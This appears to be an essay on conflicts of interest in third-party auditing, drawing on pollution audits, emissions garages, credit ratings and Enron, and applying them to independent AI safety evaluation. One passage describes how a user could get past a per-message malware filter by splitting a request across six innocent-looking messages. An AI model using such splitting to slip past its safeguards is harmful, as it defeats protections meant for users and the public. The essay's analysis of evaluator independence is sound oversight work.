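Field evidence shows how inaccurate reports can become when real money is involved. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

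*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditing worked badly when plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

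Together with the regulator, the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

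The accuracy bonus was performance pay, but unlike an ordinary contingent fee it did not favour a clean result over a dirty one.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke, while the colleges found 59% over it. Among the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

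Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants responded by reducing their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back.

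In the condition for honest reporting, random assignment brought q close to zero, because a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor, and the repeat visits raised p. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test them separately. They doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Central payment, for instance, would achieve little if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor.

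There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had visited one of those plants. Both results suggest that checking mattered a lot. The Gujarat experiment does not show that taking the choice of evaluator away from the client is enough. Some false reporting continued even under the whole package, with 39% of the particulate readings under the new rules just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

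### Car owners who can go next door

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) came closer to isolating the effect of the client's freedom to leave. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions systems at a price the state fixes, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A loyal customer's repair work is worth far more, and could exceed $2,000 a year for a popular make of car. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

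The researchers analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had the largest effect, about three times the average. New garages, which needed to win customers and could not compete on price, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

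The researchers inferred cheating from the pass rates, without running an experiment or observing any cheating directly. Two further results make it unlikely that cars in areas with many garages were simply in better condition. First, nearby competition did not raise pass rates at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's. Second, the effect appeared in cars built before 2001 and almost vanished in newer ones, whereas a difference in condition would probably not be limited to older cars. The test rules allowed the older cars more missing data from their onboard computers, which made it easier for a mechanic to pass a faulty car by wiping its record.

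A garage that passes a dirty car gives its customer what the customer wants but harms the people who breathe the air. Competition, which normally hurts businesses that serve their customers badly, therefore hurt the garages that tested honestly.

### Ratings shopping

The same problem arises with credit ratings, which are assessments of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. In ratings shopping, an issuer gets opinions from several agencies and uses the most favourable one.

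Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make an unbiased estimate with independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate will exceed the truth by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.56 if there are two agencies. Because each agency's estimate is already unbiased, a rule about the agencies' independence would not help, but publishing all three estimates would.

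There is also evidence that the agencies themselves respond to the issuer's money. Duflo and colleagues describe how Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The internal team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that produced them, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so differences between agencies can't explain the gap, but the teams may have differed in more than their exposure to clients.

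Competition also seems to have made bond ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), as summarised by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third large agency entered the market. Some theorists have concluded that a monopoly could serve investors better than two competing agencies, because issuers can't shop around when there is only one agency.

That conclusion does not hold in every market. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models which kinds of misconduct survive in different markets, and finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising. AI evaluators specialise to some extent. For example, a developer that dislikes SecureBio's result on virology can't take the same question to Apollo Research, which studies scheming.

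AI developers can shop for favorable evaluations without asking evaluators for leniency, because developers write the system cards and decide which outside tests to mention. If a developer commissions three evaluations of the same safeguard and cites only the most favorable, its readers are in the same position as the bond investors and don't know about the other two.

### When reputation was enough

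Auditors have often replied that their reputations keep them honest, and good evidence supports them. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested DeAngelo's argument within the largest accounting firms. At each of what were then the Big Five, the largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of the firm's US audit clients, so no client could threaten a whole firm. Local offices, which dealt with the clients and signed the reports, were more exposed because some had only one publicly listed client. If fee dependence made auditors lenient, the leniency should appear in those offices.

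One study examined 2,439 American companies that were losing money or running short of cash in 1996. Auditors must warn investors if they have substantial doubt that a company can survive another year, and companies dislike these warnings, which may frighten off lenders. Auditors issued warnings to 224 of the companies. The more important a client was to the local audit office, the more likely it was to get a warning, after allowing for its financial condition. In a broader sample, important clients also had smaller accruals (accounting adjustments that managers can use to improve reported profits), which suggests that auditors gave those clients less leeway.

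Reynolds and Francis attributed this to the damage that a large client's failure would do to the office. They calculated that a legal claim for a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. L grows with the size of the client, and in their data it evidently grew faster than R.

The study lacked data on actual fees, so it estimated each client's importance from the logarithm of the client's sales, a measure that depends heavily on how few clients an office had. It also assumed that auditors treated their smaller clients objectively. Francis, who held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC while the agency was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, and wrote that there was no evidence for the fear of fee dependence. The professorship might make him appear less independent to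 a reader, but it doesn't change the study's data.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen soon afterwards complicated this finding. Andersen was one of the five and had as much collateral at stake as almost any auditor in the world. According to Moore and colleagues, its most senior managers overruled recommendations about Enron from an internal group charged with upholding the firm's standards. One disaster cannot refute an average over thousands of companies, and auditors may well be strict in general and still fail badly with a few favoured clients. But Andersen's case does show that a ruinous L does not guarantee strict auditing.

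The chance of exposure probably separates the strict American auditors from the lenient ones in Gujarat. When a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean audit, the failure is public, and people who lost money have a reason to sue. Nobody traces a polluted river to a particular auditor's reading, or smog to a garage in Queens. The Gujarat regulator could decertify auditors but barely read their reports, so the chance of being caught was close to zero and the severity of the penalty made little difference.

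### A market with few developers

The numbers from these studies, such as the 29% of readings in Gujarat that were false, do not transfer to AI. The conditions that made honesty more or less profitable can still be compared, and several are less favourable to honesty in AI than in financial audit.

Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, regards the spread of an auditor's income across many clients as the key private safeguard. If an evaluator has n clients, each worth R, and would lose them all if someone exposed a false report, then L = n × R, and honest reporting is more profitable when the chance of exposure, p, is above q / n. With q at 0.5, p must be above 1.25% for an evaluator with forty clients and above 17% for one with three. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that specialises in those models can't have forty such clients. It could also work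 for governments, insurers or businesses that use AI, and their business would protect its independence as long as they cared about accuracy.

Exposure is probably less likely as well. An AI safeguard can fail publicly, for example if somebody uses a model in an attack and investigators publish how. But developers replace their models every few months, so a model may be out of use before anyone checks the report on it. Confidentiality, such as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, makes exposure even less likely. It's also unclear who would sue in place of investors.

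On the other hand, the scarcity of good evaluators gives them some protection. A developer that dismisses one of the few organisations able to test its best model may struggle to replace it, and journalists would ask why the evaluator had left. That lowers q, and it may be one reason Apollo Research felt able to criticise OpenAI's pilot while it was still running. This protection could weaken quickly, judging by the New York garages, where the first competitor had the largest effect. A developer could switch to a second firm that offered the same assessment but asked fewer awkward questions.

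Repeat measurement probably explains much of the result in Gujarat, but it would only partly work for AI evaluations. A second team can rerun a set of 400 harmful requests on the same version of a model and compare the refusals, provided that the developer keeps that version and gives the team access. Rerunning the requests cannot settle whether the safeguards are adequate, because two honest experts may disagree about that. A bonus for agreement could therefore reward evaluators for guessing what each other would write.

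The psychological findings depend least on the structure of the market, because the volunteers were biased whatever they earned and whether or not they had met their clients. These findings also apply to evaluators who refuse fees. For METR at Anthropic, R is free tokens and access instead of cash. Nobody has published an estimate of what that access is worth to METR, and one would be hard to make because no other organisation sells it.

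## Does selling other services to the same client make audits worse?

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. After Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, many people blamed the consulting for the bad audits. Accounting researchers have since looked for the same effect at thousands of other companies and found very little on average, though some kinds of work and some clients look riskier than others.

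### What Andersen sold Enron

Andersen audited Enron's published accounts, advised the company, and did some of its internal auditing, the checks a company makes on its own records. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". The U.S. Senate (2002) subcommittee that investigated Enron's board found that most directors saw no problem with it. The chairman of the board's audit committee thought it was a real benefit that Andersen helped design the company's most complex transactions from the start.

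Those transactions included the Raptors, entities that were supposed to protect Enron's reported profits if certain investments lost value. The protection relied heavily on Enron's own shares. When Enron wound the Raptors up, it recorded a $710 million loss and reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Andersen had charged about $1.3 million for its work on them. The Powers Report, from an earlier inquiry, found that Andersen had advised Enron on them at every step. An Andersen auditor who objected to the Raptors in 2001 would have been criticising Andersen's own advice.

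Andersen's staff repeatedly raised concerns about the Raptors, but Enron's directors said nobody had told them. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his Enron oversight role. When a senator later asked the chairman of Enron's audit committee whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no and added that auditors "would not last very long if they did that."

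The case is strong evidence that Andersen reviewed its own work, but much weaker evidence that the consulting fees bought a lenient audit. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, testified, "I do not believe the fees we received compromised our independence" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says*). He told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2001 that Andersen had made two errors about Enron's off-the-books entities. He said the larger one happened because the auditors lacked critical information. An outside investor had to supply 3% of an entity's capital, and the auditors didn't know that a different part of Enron had given that investor an offsetting balance. He called the other error an honest mistake of judgement.

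Berardino had an obvious interest in these explanations, but either could be true of an auditor that sold no consulting. The audit alone was worth $25 million a year, so Andersen would have had plenty to lose even without the other work. Habib's 2012 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, quotes the accounting researchers DeFond and Francis, who saw "no evidence whatsoever" that non-audit fees and services had caused Andersen's problems at Enron. That seems right about the fees but too generous about the services, given that Andersen had helped to design the Raptors.

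### Extra income or extra knowledge

Economists have good reasons to expect that consulting for an audit client could either harm or improve the audit. A second contract makes the condition for honest reporting harder to meet, because it increases the profit the auditor could lose by issuing an unwelcome report. The auditor may also end up judging its own consulting work.

The argument that consulting improves audits goes back to Simunic (1984), among others. An accounting firm that does both jobs can use what it learns from one in the other. Suppose a firm installs a company's billing system and later audits its sales. Its staff already know that the system counts an order twice if somebody edits it after shipping, so they check for duplicates immediately. Auditors from another firm might take weeks to find the fault, or miss it. However, the first firm's staff would be reporting a fault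 in a system that their own firm had installed.

As Habib describes the argument, Simunic also cautioned that if doing both jobs saves money, the accounting firm may keep some of the saving as profit, which it would lose if it lost the client. The same knowledge that improves an audit can therefore also make the auditor more anxious to please the client. People who cite the benefits tend to leave out this caution.

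Beck, Frecka and Solomon (1988) later proposed that services a client buys every year produce useful knowledge and reduce the threat to the auditor's independence, while one-off projects increase that threat. Arruñada argued that selling other services gives an auditor more reputation to lose if it is caught covering up for a client.

If consulting for a client makes auditors both better informed and less willing to object, the two effects could cancel out. A comparison of companies that buy a lot of consulting from their auditors with companies that buy little may then show no difference in average audit quality. Investors could still be harmed at a company whose auditor understood a problem and didn't report it.

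### Profits that just beat the forecast

Researchers had little American data until February 5, 2001, when an SEC rule began requiring public companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for the audit and for everything else. The SEC had expected other services to be a minor business. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the SEC's data suggested that just over a quarter of audit clients bought any, and that these sales made up only 10% of the Big Five firms' revenue. In the first disclosures, more than 95% of companies had bought other services, which made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

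Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used these disclosures to study 3,074 non-financial companies. They could not observe audit quality directly, so they looked for signs that managers had adjusted reported profits and that auditors had let them.

One sign that a company has adjusted its reported profit is that the profit meets analysts' forecasts or beats them by a single cent per share. Without any adjustment, about as many companies should just miss the forecast as just beat it. Companies that spent a larger share of their auditor's fees on non-audit services were less likely to fall just short and more likely to meet the forecast or beat it by a cent. A typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast was 8% higher if that share was in the top quarter of companies rather than the bottom quarter.

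The second sign is unusual accruals. A company's total accruals are its net income minus the cash from its operations, and researchers subtract the accruals that they would expect:

discretionary accruals = (net income − operating cash flow) − expected accruals

Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million, but its operations brought in only $6 million in cash. The $4 million difference is its accruals, perhaps sales that customers haven't paid for yet. If a model of the industry predicts accruals of $3 million, the remaining $1 million is discretionary. There may be an innocent reason for it, or managers may have recorded next year's sales early. Frankel and his co-authors measured the size of discretionary accruals regardless of sign, because managers also understate profits in good years so that they can report them in bad ones. They found that companies that bought more non-audit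 services had larger discretionary accruals.

In another of the study's tests, heavy buyers were no more likely than others to report a slight rise in profit over the previous year. Nelson attributes this to investors at the time caring more about forecasts. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted the result.

On the measure they used, the ratio of non-audit fees to total fees, Enron was close to the sample average. Non-audit services made up about 52% of what it paid Andersen. Enron stood out for how much it paid and what Andersen did for the money, which the ratio doesn't capture. A company that pays $1 for its audit and $1 for advice gets the same score as one that pays $10 million for each.

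Another weakness of the ratio is that it rises when the audit gets cheaper. Frankel and his co-authors found that companies with higher audit fees showed fewer signs of adjusted profits, so part of their result could come from clients that paid for a less thorough audit, whatever else they bought.

### The challenge, and a more detailed answer

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) soon disputed the result in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?* They adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, and their results differed from those of Frankel and his co-authors. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. Performance matters because a fast-growing company tends to have unusual accruals for legitimate reasons, such as unpaid invoices from many new customers. It may also need more advice on tax, software and acquisitions, so a researcher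 who ignores growth could wrongly attribute the accruals to the advice.

The dispute may have been partly political. Habib quotes Francis, who believed the first study had upset the accounting establishment and that some academics wanted it refuted. Francis noted that leading accounting journals rarely publish replications or studies that find no effect, yet they published several on this subject. Publication bias, which usually favours striking results, may therefore have favoured reassuring ones in this case.

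*Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices and Corporate Governance* (Larcker and Richardson, 2003), which Ernst & Young helped to fund, offered a way to reconcile the findings. It used data on 3,424 companies for 2000 and 2001. Most earlier studies had fitted a single line to all companies, which assumes that fees have the same effect at every company. Larcker and Richardson used a statistical method that sorts companies into groups and fits a separate line to each group.

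Like Frankel and his co-authors, they found that across the whole sample, companies tended to have larger accruals when non-audit services made up a higher share of the auditor's fees. But the link came from a group of companies that made up only 8.5% of the sample. These companies tended to be smaller, with more of their shares held by insiders and fewer by large investment institutions. Few people outside management could restrain the managers, so it mattered more whether the auditor did.

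Larcker and Richardson's other measures gave the opposite result. Companies had smaller accruals when they provided a larger share of the audit firm's total revenue or paid unusually high fees. This link was also strongest at weakly governed companies. Larcker and Richardson concluded that auditors were protecting their reputations, much as Reynolds and Francis had argued about local offices. The results suggest that auditors have the most influence, for better or worse, where other oversight is weak. They don't explain why one measure of client payments was linked to harm and another to the reverse, in the same data and overlapping groups of companies.

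### Warnings to investors

An auditor's warning that a company may not survive the year is easier to interpret than an accrual, because the auditor decides whether to issue the warning. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned more from other services gave fewer of these warnings. Among 944 companies in financial distress, they found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees.

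An early version of this study made the news within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times article *Study Says No Clash in Accountants' Dual Role* (2002) reported that auditors were more likely to warn clients who paid relatively high audit fees. The published paper reports no such link, which shows how easily a result in this field can change with the details of the analysis. Both versions reached the same main finding, that non-audit fees made no difference.

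That finding can't be assumed to hold for every judgement an auditor makes. A bankruptcy exposes a missing warning, so an auditor that wanted to do a client a favour would take less risk by accepting an optimistic estimate of unpaid bills, which hardly anyone outside the company could check. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the broader possibility that warnings and accruals are too imprecise as measures to detect a real loss of quality.

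Evidence from other countries is less reassuring. *A meta‐analysis of the determinants of modified audit opinion decisions* pooled studies of modified opinions, a wider category of audit reports that carry a reservation or warning. Clients that paid higher non-audit fees were less likely to receive a modified opinion, but the effect was statistically significant only in studies from outside the United States. This may be because American auditors face a greater risk of being sued.

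*Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) used a more direct measure than most studies, internal ratings of how well auditors had done their work. It found no average link between these ratings and non-audit fees. However, the University of Kentucky's summary of the research, *Have you kept your auditor too long*, adds that for private clients the quality of the audit process seemed to fall as non-audit fees rose. This would fit the idea that exposure keeps auditors strict, since private companies have no public shareholders to read their accounts. The evidence is only suggestive, because private companies differ from public ones in many other ways.

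### Which service was it?

Most studies group together everything an auditor sells besides the audit. This is a serious limitation, because a tax return and a new accounting system create different risks. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) separates the different types of service.

Their outcome measure was the restatement, in which a company withdraws and corrects published accounts. They matched each company that had restated its accounts between 1995 and 2000 with a company of similar revenue that had the same auditor and was in the same industry. Comparing clients of the same audit firm removes some differences between auditors. The fees were not public in those years. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2003) explained in a letter to the SEC, written while the work was in progress, that six of the seven largest audit firms had supplied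 the fees under confidentiality agreements, divided into six categories of service. At that stage they had 825 observations, 382 of them from companies that had restated.

Kinney and colleagues found no significant evidence that companies restated their accounts more often if they had paid their auditor to design financial information systems or do internal auditing. Congress banned both services for audit clients in 2002. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor restated less often, while those that paid more for "unspecified" services restated somewhat more often. Both patterns appeared mostly among larger companies.

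The tax result is the best evidence that other work can improve an audit. An accountant who prepares a company's tax return has to study its transactions closely and may catch errors before the accounts are published. But the researchers asked only for the total paid for tax work, so they could not tell whether routine returns or elaborate tax-reduction schemes were responsible. The tax work might also not be the cause, since companies that manage their finances carefully could have fewer errors anyway and be more likely to hire their auditors for tax work.

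The result for systems design and internal audit is harder to interpret than it looks, because a company restates its accounts only if they contain an error and someone notices it. Suppose an auditor designs a client's accounting system badly. The accounts then contain more errors, but the auditor makes the same assumptions when checking them and overlooks the errors. If self-review works like this, it could increase errors while leaving the number of restatements about the same.

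Larcker and Richardson point out that a restatement can also happen because a good auditor forced a reluctant client to correct its accounts.

### The contract that hasn't been signed yet

Nearly all of these studies measure what the client pays now, but the argument about incentives concerns what the auditor expects to earn in future. Current fees may be a poor guide to that. For example, a client that has bought everything it needs offers less future revenue than one that has bought almost nothing and is about to replace its computers.

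Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, tested whether audits were worse at companies that bought relatively few other services from their auditor in one year and considerably more in the next. They used data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, when audit partners were under pressure to sell such services to their audit clients. They measured discretionary accruals, adjusted for performance as Ashbaugh and colleagues had recommended, and classification shifting, in which a company reports ordinary costs as unusual ones. Classification shifting leaves total profit unchanged but makes the business look more profitable to investors who ignore unusual items.

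Both signs of adjusted profits were stronger in the year before the extra purchases, especially at companies with strong reasons to adjust their profits. This pattern is more consistent with an ambitious partner trying to meet a sales target than with the Enron directors' blindness to fees. Such a partner might let an awkward matter pass during the audit and win a software contract months later.

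Researchers can't see what the partner expected, only what the client later bought. A client might have bought more because it was pleased with a lenient audit, even if the partner hadn't expected it to. Investors would have been misled either way. Alternatively, companies about to reorganise may both adjust their profits and need more advice. Still, the study explains why comparisons based on current fees could miss a real problem, and it tests the theory more directly than they do.

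The hope of future sales can affect a whole firm as well as a single audit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the use of auditors' other services grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, enough to quadruple in six years, while audits grew by 9% a year. Ambitious employees will see better chances of promotion in the faster-growing business. Causholli and colleagues suggest that regulators look at how audit firms pay their partners, since a partner whose bonus depends on revenue will want to sell more regardless of the rules on individual contracts.

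Low audit fees may add to the pressure. Beardsley, Omer and Lassila (2014), in *How Do Audit Firms Respond to Fee Pressure?*, found that the audit offices under the most pressure to cut audit fees increased their sales of other services more than other offices did. Such an office depends on its consulting even if it sells none to a particular client, and that client's audit can suffer from neglect even if the auditor has no wish to please the client.

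*How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services* (Friedman and Mahieux, 2021) mathematically models competition in the markets for audits and for other services. In the model, auditors invest more in the quality of their audits if they can't sell other services to their audit clients. But some clients may then move to a worse auditor, perhaps because they would rather keep the better firm as their consultant, and average audit quality can fall.

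### A correlation of 0.02

Habib combined the results of the earlier studies and found that higher non-audit fees were associated with slightly worse financial reporting. The average correlation was 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

If half of all companies bought a lot from their auditor and the other half bought little, and half of all companies had poor accounts, a correlation of 0.02 would mean that 51% of the heavy buyers had poor accounts, compared with 49% of the light buyers. That difference is too small for any investor to use to pick out a bad audit.

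When Habib separated the outcomes, higher fees were associated with more adjustment of profits, fewer warnings that a company might fail, and less investor trust in reported profits. The average combines these with other dissimilar outcomes, so it is a rough number. It would also hide severe but rare harm. If consulting ruined the audits of the 8.5% of companies that Larcker and Richardson identified and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be about a twelfth of the effect on those companies.

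The studies disagree partly because nobody assigns consulting contracts at random. Some companies voluntarily stop their auditors from selling them services that the law allows, and the kind of board that does this probably also insists on careful accounts. Consulting would then look harmful even if it had no effect on the accounts. Antle and colleagues (2002), whose work Larcker and Richardson describe, tried to address this by jointly estimating what determines fees and accruals. With this method, higher non-audit fees were associated with lower abnormal accruals in 2,443 yearly observations of British companies. The sign of the result depended on the method, which is a reason to distrust confident claims in either direction.

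A better test would compare several evaluators of the same company when only some of them sell it other services. This is rarely possible in financial audit, because a company normally has one auditor. The New York garages come a little closer, since competition affected only those that served the public and could hope for repair work. But those garages also had customers to lose, unlike the others, so the prospect of repair work may not be the only reason for the difference.

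The evidence that selling other services to an audit client makes the auditor look less independent is stronger than the evidence that it makes audits worse. Frankel and his co-authors found that shares of companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees did slightly worse on the day the companies disclosed those fees, though Ashbaugh and colleagues got different results. *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, a review of about forty years of research, found no "smoking gun" linking these services to failed audits. It also found evidence that companies paying their auditors large fees for these services have significantly lower share prices.

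A company pays for an audit largely so that outsiders will believe its accounts. If investors trust the accounts less because the auditor also sells software, the company gets less for its money, even if the audit was excellent and the investors are wrong to worry.

### Safeguards, training data and safety cases

Nobody can yet repeat these studies on AI evaluators, because developers rarely publish how much they pay evaluators or for which services. Guesses could be far off. Before companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors, the SEC thought about a quarter of them bought other services from those auditors, when nearly all did. If AI developers disclosed these payments, AI would suit the better test, since several evaluators often examine the same model and only some of them sell the developer anything else.

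The most dangerous service an AI evaluator could sell seems to be designing a safeguard that it will later judge. This is the closest parallel to Andersen's work on the Raptors. Suppose a vendor designs the filter that stops a model from helping with malware, and decides that the filter should read each message separately. A year later, the developer asks the vendor whether the filter is adequate. A user could get past it by splitting a request across six innocent-looking messages, but the vendor's staff already consider that design question settled. If they reopen it, they have to tell a customer that the filter they sold doesn't work.

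The evidence for ranking this first is one disaster and an argument that errors can stay hidden. The restatement study found no measurable harm from selling systems design to audit clients, and defenders of the practice can fairly cite it. But restatements happen in public, after new managers or regulators have gone through the books, whereas an evaluator's mistake about a safeguard might be discovered only when somebody exploits it.

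The designer knows the filter better than anyone else, so the gain in knowledge could be larger here than in accounting, where standard rules make a company's books fairly easy for a newcomer to follow. This is a good reason to have the designer explain the filter to the evaluator, but not much of a reason to let the designer judge it.

**Supplying training data** raises the problem Causholli and colleagues identified, because each new model needs new data and a supplier can always hope for another order. The vendor with the most to gain may be one that currently sells the developer very little. Suppose it has a trial order for $50,000 and expects one for $5 million if the trial goes well. A register of current payments would show only the $50,000, and a limit on fee dependence would not apply.

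The supplier can find some defence in Beck, Frecka and Solomon's distinction, because its work recurs and recurring work is supposed to build useful knowledge. But the supplier mainly learns what the developer wanted the model to learn, and may learn little about how the model behaves after training, which is what an evaluation tests. An accountant who prepares the tax return, by contrast, works with the same transactions the auditor has to check.

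**Advising on a safety case** is harder to classify. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some advice is part of any good evaluation. Auditors routinely tell clients to correct their accounts, and METR did something similar when its review led it to expect changes in Anthropic's risk report. An evaluator that points out a lack of evidence in the section on monitoring has no work of its own to defend later, but one that drafts the section or recommends the test to fill the gap has a stake in whether the section holds up.

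An adviser paid by the day to prepare a safety case has in effect promised that a respectable case is possible, and may find it awkward to report that the system isn't safe enough. The adviser also risks becoming an advocate for the developer, especially if it helps present the case to a regulator.

Tax work suggests which services might be safer to sell to an audit client. The task has a definite end, and a tax authority may check the accountant's work. The AI equivalent might be a vendor that tests a developer's office network for security holes while also evaluating whether the developer's models could help make biological weapons. The vendor would still have a fee to lose, but it would not be evaluating its own work, and an intruder or another security firm could expose poor security testing.

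The risk depends on the client as much as on the service. Larcker and Richardson found the harmful link at companies where few outsiders could restrain the managers, and the Kentucky summary reported one at private companies. If an AI developer has an active board, government testers with access to its models and staff who are free to speak, an evaluator that also sells it training data is one check among several. At a developer with none of these, the same sale could compromise the only outside opinion.

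## What goes wrong when the same tests and tools serve development, validation and audit?

Three teams that share no staff, owners or finances can still miss the same fault in an AI model if they use the same tests and tools. Suppose a developer's engineers, its separate validation team and an outside auditor all run the same vendor's 400 harmful requests and use the same AI model to decide which answers count as refusals. If none of the requests spreads an attack over several messages, all three teams will miss a weakness to such attacks and report that the safeguards held. If the scoring model wrongly classifies a polite but complete answer as a refusal, all three teams will report the same error. A shared platform can also hide faults from all three, for instance by cutting off long transcripts before anyone reads the end.

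The second and third teams may catch mistakes, such as the first team running the test on the wrong version of the model, but they tell us very little about whether the test is any good.

### How much a second checker adds

Probability theory gives a simple way to work out how much a second checker is worth. Let pA be the chance that checker A misses a particular fault, and pB the chance that checker B does. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if a miss by one tells us nothing about the other. If they have the same miss rate, a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same faults. Then

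chance that both miss = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the chance that two unrelated checkers both miss a fault, and the second is the extra risk from what they have in common. If each checker misses 10% of faults, the two together miss 1% when ρ is 0 and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, they miss 10%, because the second checker finds nothing that the first missed.

Hiring more checkers helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to convert n correlated checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

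equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, three teams provide as much information as one and a half independent teams, and a thousand provide as much as just under two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

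Some faults, such as a trick that fools every model in a family, may also escape any number of similar checkers. If 4.6% of faults are like this, three checkers from that family will all miss about 4.6% of faults, and adding more checkers won't reduce that share. However, Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that the same data on pairs of checkers would also fit an explanation in which faults vary in difficulty. In that case, nine checkers would all miss only 0.9%. Telling the two explanations apart requires panels of at least three checkers, and nobody has run that experiment on AI audits.

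Using completely separate tools doesn't eliminate correlated errors. In 1986 Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that different people had written to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent, because some inputs were hard for everyone.

### How banks check their models

Banks have long used mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly issued guidance on how banks should check these models, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are objective, understand the model, and have enough influence to get it changed.

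The guidance said that validators should generally not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in its approval. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. Validators were supposed to examine the model's design and the evidence for it, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Internal auditors checked whether this process was working, without repeating it.

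Under SR 11-7, a bank had to validate the models it bought from vendors. Vendors often keep their code secret, so the bank had to ask for the vendor's test results and run its own tests on its own data. It also had to plan for the vendor withdrawing the product. By the same standard, a developer that buys a test suite should check for itself whether the 400 requests resemble the attacks its users attempt. SR 11-7 also warned that if several models relied on the same data, assumptions or methods, one error could affect them all at once, which is similar to the problem of a shared test set.

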